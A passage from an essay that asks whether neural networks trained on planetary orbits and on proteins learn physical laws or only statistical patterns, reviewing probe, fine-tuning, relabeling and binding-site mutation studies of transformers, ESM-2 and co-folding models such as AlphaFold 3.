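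Boyd's account suggests checking whether a feature predicts properties other than those used to find it. Proteins with the zinc-finger pattern also share a fold, and many bind DNA. If the thirty proteins that activate latent 7,302 also shared a binding partner, that would be evidence that they form a kind. The members of a grue-like group would have no particular tendency to share anything else.

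### A model that predicts orbits

A neural network also has to extend its training data in one of many possible ways, and accurate predictions may not show which way it has chosen. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Kepler had described their orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Newton explained the ellipses with a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

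F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The two accounts make the same predictions for an undisturbed planet but different ones if something changes. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at the speed √(GM/r), where M is the Sun's mass and r is the planet's distance from the Sun, and the Sun suddenly loses half its mass. The speed needed to escape the lighter Sun is √(2G(M/2)/r) = √(GM/r), which is the speed the planet already has. By Newton's law the planet leaves and never returns, while someone who only extended the old curve would predict another lap.

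Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given a sequence of positions in a system it had not seen, it predicted the next ones, and its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of their variation. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples, since the force follows directly from the masses and positions.

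The predicted forces were poor. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on forces from 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended on a planet's mass but not on its distance from the Sun. The search found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

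The same study suggests that such models instead learn enough to perform their training task. Models trained on the board game Othello nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The model had kept less information than the full state of the game.

The format of the orbit data may also have contributed to the failure. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.0143 astronomical units wide (one unit is Earth's distance from the Sun). Over a weekly step, the Sun's pull shifts Earth about 0.0145 units from where a straight line extended from its last two positions would put it, so the shift is about one bin wide. Calculating this shift from three rounded positions gives a typical error of about 0.010 units, so a model could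 hardly estimate the force from a few neighbouring positions. Fitting a curve to a long history would work much better.

### What other models of orbits learned

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the evidence. They repeated the experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the forces it predicted correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. Fine-tuning the whole model gave a correlation of 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained suns of only one mass, and fine-tuning had weakened the model's representations of speed and distance.

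Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. In a simulated supernova, Internò and colleagues' models predicted the next state badly, and a probe found almost no information about energy in them. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71, apparently by teaching the models the answer during the test.

These are good reasons not to use fine-tuning to measure what a model already contains, but weaker evidence that the model had learned Newton's law. The probe's force estimates were off by about a quarter on average, and the formula fitted to them had a 1/r² term and an extra term involving distance and mass. A probe also tests only whether information is present, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked whether the model relies on it when learning a new task.

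Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the model's built-in assumptions. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training positions, so that the model learned to cope with its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use. The table gives the share of variation that linear probes explained:

| Past positions available | Dimensions of the ellipse | Force |
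|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, the model represented the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler did. With only two positions, it represented the force. A short calculation shows why. If the time step Δt is small, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

A model that receives the current and previous positions lacks only the acceleration, so it must compute the acceleration to predict well. The force is then nearly a by-product of accurate prediction, so the 0.999 is less surprising than it looks.

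The success also depended on knowing the answer, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions to match Newton's equation, which needs exactly two. A scientist studying an unknown process wouldn't have that guidance. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so even the force-based model would fail to predict that a planet would escape if its sun lost half its mass. That model should handle a planet knocked onto a new path better than a model given 100 positions, because the two latest positions would reflect the new speed, while most of the 100 would come from the old orbit.

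The model with the longer history predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A researcher choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have picked the model that learned Kepler's ellipses over the one that learned Newton's force.

Still, a pattern can be a step towards a law. The square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun (Kepler's third law). A planet in a circular orbit has acceleration 4π²r/T², which is proportional to 1/r² because T² is proportional to r³. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) built a symbolic regression method that works in stages and used it to get from Kepler's third law to universal gravitation. They argue that searching for the final formula in one step tends to give long expressions with no physical meaning.

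### Protein models and the physics of folding

Nobody has a formula like Newton's to compare with a protein language model. But folding depends on physical forces, so researchers can look for cases where the physics and the evolutionary record should lead to different predictions.

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) found such cases in isoforms, alternative versions of a protein from the same gene. They chose 18 isoforms that lack part of a folded region. One, a version of myoglobin, lacks two of the helices that normally pack against the rest. Without them, water-repelling residues would be exposed to water, and the remainder would probably not keep its shape. Yet ESMFold, which builds on ESM-2, predicted almost the same structure for the remainder as in the complete protein, deviating by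 an average of 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2's predictions had the same problem. No laboratory had determined the structures of these isoforms, so the argument rests on how implausible the predicted shapes are.

Zhang and colleagues then examined how much of a sequence ESM-2 needs to predict that two segments touch. They hid everything except the two segments, each 11 residues long, and gradually revealed more. For segments close together in the chain, revealing about 16 residues beside each one recovered half of the predicted contacts. Revealing residues next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. In one starch-binding protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 neighbouring residues revealed on each side and fully present with 14.

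A model that calculated the forces throughout the protein shouldn't depend so sharply on one more residue. The jump looks more like recognition, as when one more letter makes a word identifiable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of motifs that tend to occur together. They also estimate roughly how much storage this would take. With four contacts per residue, 20,000 protein families of 256 residues have about 10 million pairs of residues in contact, counting each pair once. Each pair requires 20 × 20 numbers, one for each combination of amino acids, which makes about 4 billion in all. ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion parameters. This is consistent with storage but only suggestive, since a model could use the same number of parameters in other ways.

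### Renaming the amino acids

Later evidence complicates the use of the word "coevolution". In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) relabeled the amino acids consistently throughout protein families. Suppose two positions read K–E in half of a family and E–K in the other half. If W replaces every K and G replaces every E, the positions read W–G and G–W. They still vary together perfectly, so a classical method based on these statistics predicts the same contacts as before.

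When researchers renamed all twenty amino acids at random, the medium-sized ESM-2, a protein language model, retained only 1.5% of its original top predicted contacts. When they swapped letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, it retained 65.5%. The number of changes doesn't explain the difference. In the protein cytochrome c, swaps within groups changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved about 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved about 1%.

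Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models match patterns of particular amino acids instead of calculating contacts from coevolution. This rules out ESM-2 working like the classical method. It is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' account, because a model that had stored motifs as their usual amino acid sequences would also fail when someone replaced those amino acids with others.

The test is also not evidence against the model having learned physics. K and E stand for amino acids whose opposite charges attract, while W and G stand for tryptophan and glycine, which have no such attraction. A real protein with the renamed sequence would probably not fold into the original shape, so a model that had learned physics should also change its prediction. We would expect such a model to tolerate chemically similar swaps, but we would expect the same of a model that had learned which substitutions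 evolution tends to accept.

The isoforms therefore remain the better evidence against a physical reading. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their review, *AI for Biologists*, saying that models can predict structures accurately without having learned the physics and chemistry of folding. Structure predictors do represent shape. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applied SAEs to the part of ESMFold that turns ESM-2's activations into a structure, and classified 91% of that part's representation of residue pairs as geometric. But geometry describes where the residues end up, and a mechanism of folding would also have to include what moves them there.

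### Ligands that should no longer fit

Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. AlphaFold 3 is the best known. On a standard test where researchers supply the location of the binding site, it places over 93% of ligands correctly, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, an older physics-based program.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed binding sites to see whether the models' predictions would change accordingly. Their first example was the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. They replaced all 11 residues of its binding site in three ways. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that ATP binds to. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky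 and filled the space. The third used residues with properties unlike the originals.

All four models left ATP in place after the change to glycine, even though the positive charges that attract it were gone. When phenylalanine filled the site, two models still put ATP entirely inside it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that was not in the data. Three models placed the inhibitor correctly in the normal enzyme and hardly moved it in the altered ones. Across 285 complexes, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position after each kind of change.

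Nobody made these altered proteins, so some of the ligands might still bind, particularly in the glycine versions, which leave an empty space. A co-folding model also has to put the ligand somewhere, and it may default to the original binding site when nothing fits. These objections don't explain the overlapping atoms, which are physically impossible whether or not the ligand binds.

The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, the model Chai-1 moved it out of its binding site after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 hardly moved it at all.

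More recent work on Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, also gives mixed results. A protein moves among several shapes, and physics determines how much time it spends in each. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to sample the rare shapes that Boltz-2 can generate and estimate how probable the model makes them. The changes of shape were physically reasonable, but the model overestimated the probability of shapes like those in crystals, which supply most of the experimental structures. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and has also memorised.

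### Whether a pattern is enough

One objection is that these results set the wrong standard. If two positions have changed together across thousands of species, that is a fact about the history of life, and a model that finds it has found something in nature. Much accepted science began with patterns that nobody could yet explain, and those patterns still count as discoveries. In 1950 Erwin Chargaff reported that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine and about as much guanine as cytosine. Three years later, James Watson and Francis Crick explained this with a double helix in which adenine pairs with thymine and guanine with cytosine. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the element gallium from gaps in the periodic table decades before physicists could explain the table with electrons.

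Coevolution also helps predict which residues touch. Biologists used it for this before protein language models existed, and 80% of the contacts that Zhang and colleagues extracted from ESM-2 were correct, compared with 67% of those from a classical method.

The opposing view is that people often want a result so they can predict what will happen when conditions change, and they can't do that from a pattern. A drug designer, for example, needs to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding. A model that still places the drug in a binding site filled with phenylalanine can't be used to predict that, however well it does on natural proteins. Reporting the model's features as the mechanism of binding encourages others to rely on the model in cases where it fails.

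The first view is right that a new pattern of coevolution would be a discovery, and the second is right that calling it a mechanism would be a mistake. Two positions can vary together because the residues touch or because the species that share them have a common ancestor, so "these positions vary together" is a safer claim than "these residues interact".

Woodward's idea of grading generalisations suggests that researchers should also state the range over which a pattern holds. Cai and colleagues recommend something similar for whole models. They would have researchers state a model's "knowledge boundary", meaning the inputs, tasks and conditions for which its outputs are reliable. For a latent, researchers might say that the pattern holds in natural bacterial proteins but is untested in designed ones. Scientists came to trust the periodic table partly because Mendeleev's predictions went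 beyond the known elements, and they could come to trust a latent in the same way.

### Which questions a model can answer

Timo Freiesleben and colleagues offer a more exact way to set these limits in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something, as m₁ stands for a mass in Newton's formula. They argue that the parts of a neural network generally don't, so explaining a single part usually tells us about the network, not the world. The network as a whole can still represent the world, because training makes its predictions approximate real relationships in the data.

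They therefore recommend that a researcher start by stating her question in terms of the probabilities behind the data, then check whether a perfect predictor would be enough to answer it. If so, she can calculate the answer from the trained model's predictions and estimate the error due to imperfect training and limited data. If not, analyzing a real predictor won't answer it either without further assumptions or data. Questions about cause and effect usually fall into this second group.

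A perfect version of ESM-2 would give the exact probability of every amino acid at a hidden position in the kinds of protein it was trained on. That determines which questions it could answer:

| Question | Would perfect predictions be enough? |
|---|---|
| How often is this residue a histidine, given the rest of the sequence? | Yes |
| Which positions vary together in known proteins? | Yes |
| Do proteins with this pattern bind zinc? | No, this also needs measurements of binding |
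| Would the protein still fold with cobalt in place of zinc? | No, this needs an experiment or a physical theory |

Planetary orbits show the advantage of using a model's predictions instead of its internal features. Liu and colleagues' more accurate model represented ellipses, so someone searching its activations for Newton's force would not have found it. But a researcher could take the model's predicted positions, calculate the acceleration from every three successive positions, and plot it against distance from the sun. If the time steps were short enough, the points would follow 1/r², however the model had arrived at its predictions. The result would still apply only to suns with the same mass as in the training data.

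Freiesleben and colleagues' approach fits less well when nobody has a question yet. An SAE is meant to find parts of a network that do stand for something, and it can draw attention to a pattern no one would have thought to ask about. Latent 7,302 might lead a biologist to ask why thirty proteins share a short sequence. The mutation experiment would establish that the proteins need the sequence for something other than folding, and that need is a phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense. To find the mechanism, the biologist would have to identify what the sequence binds or does, then predict what happens when that partner is missing.
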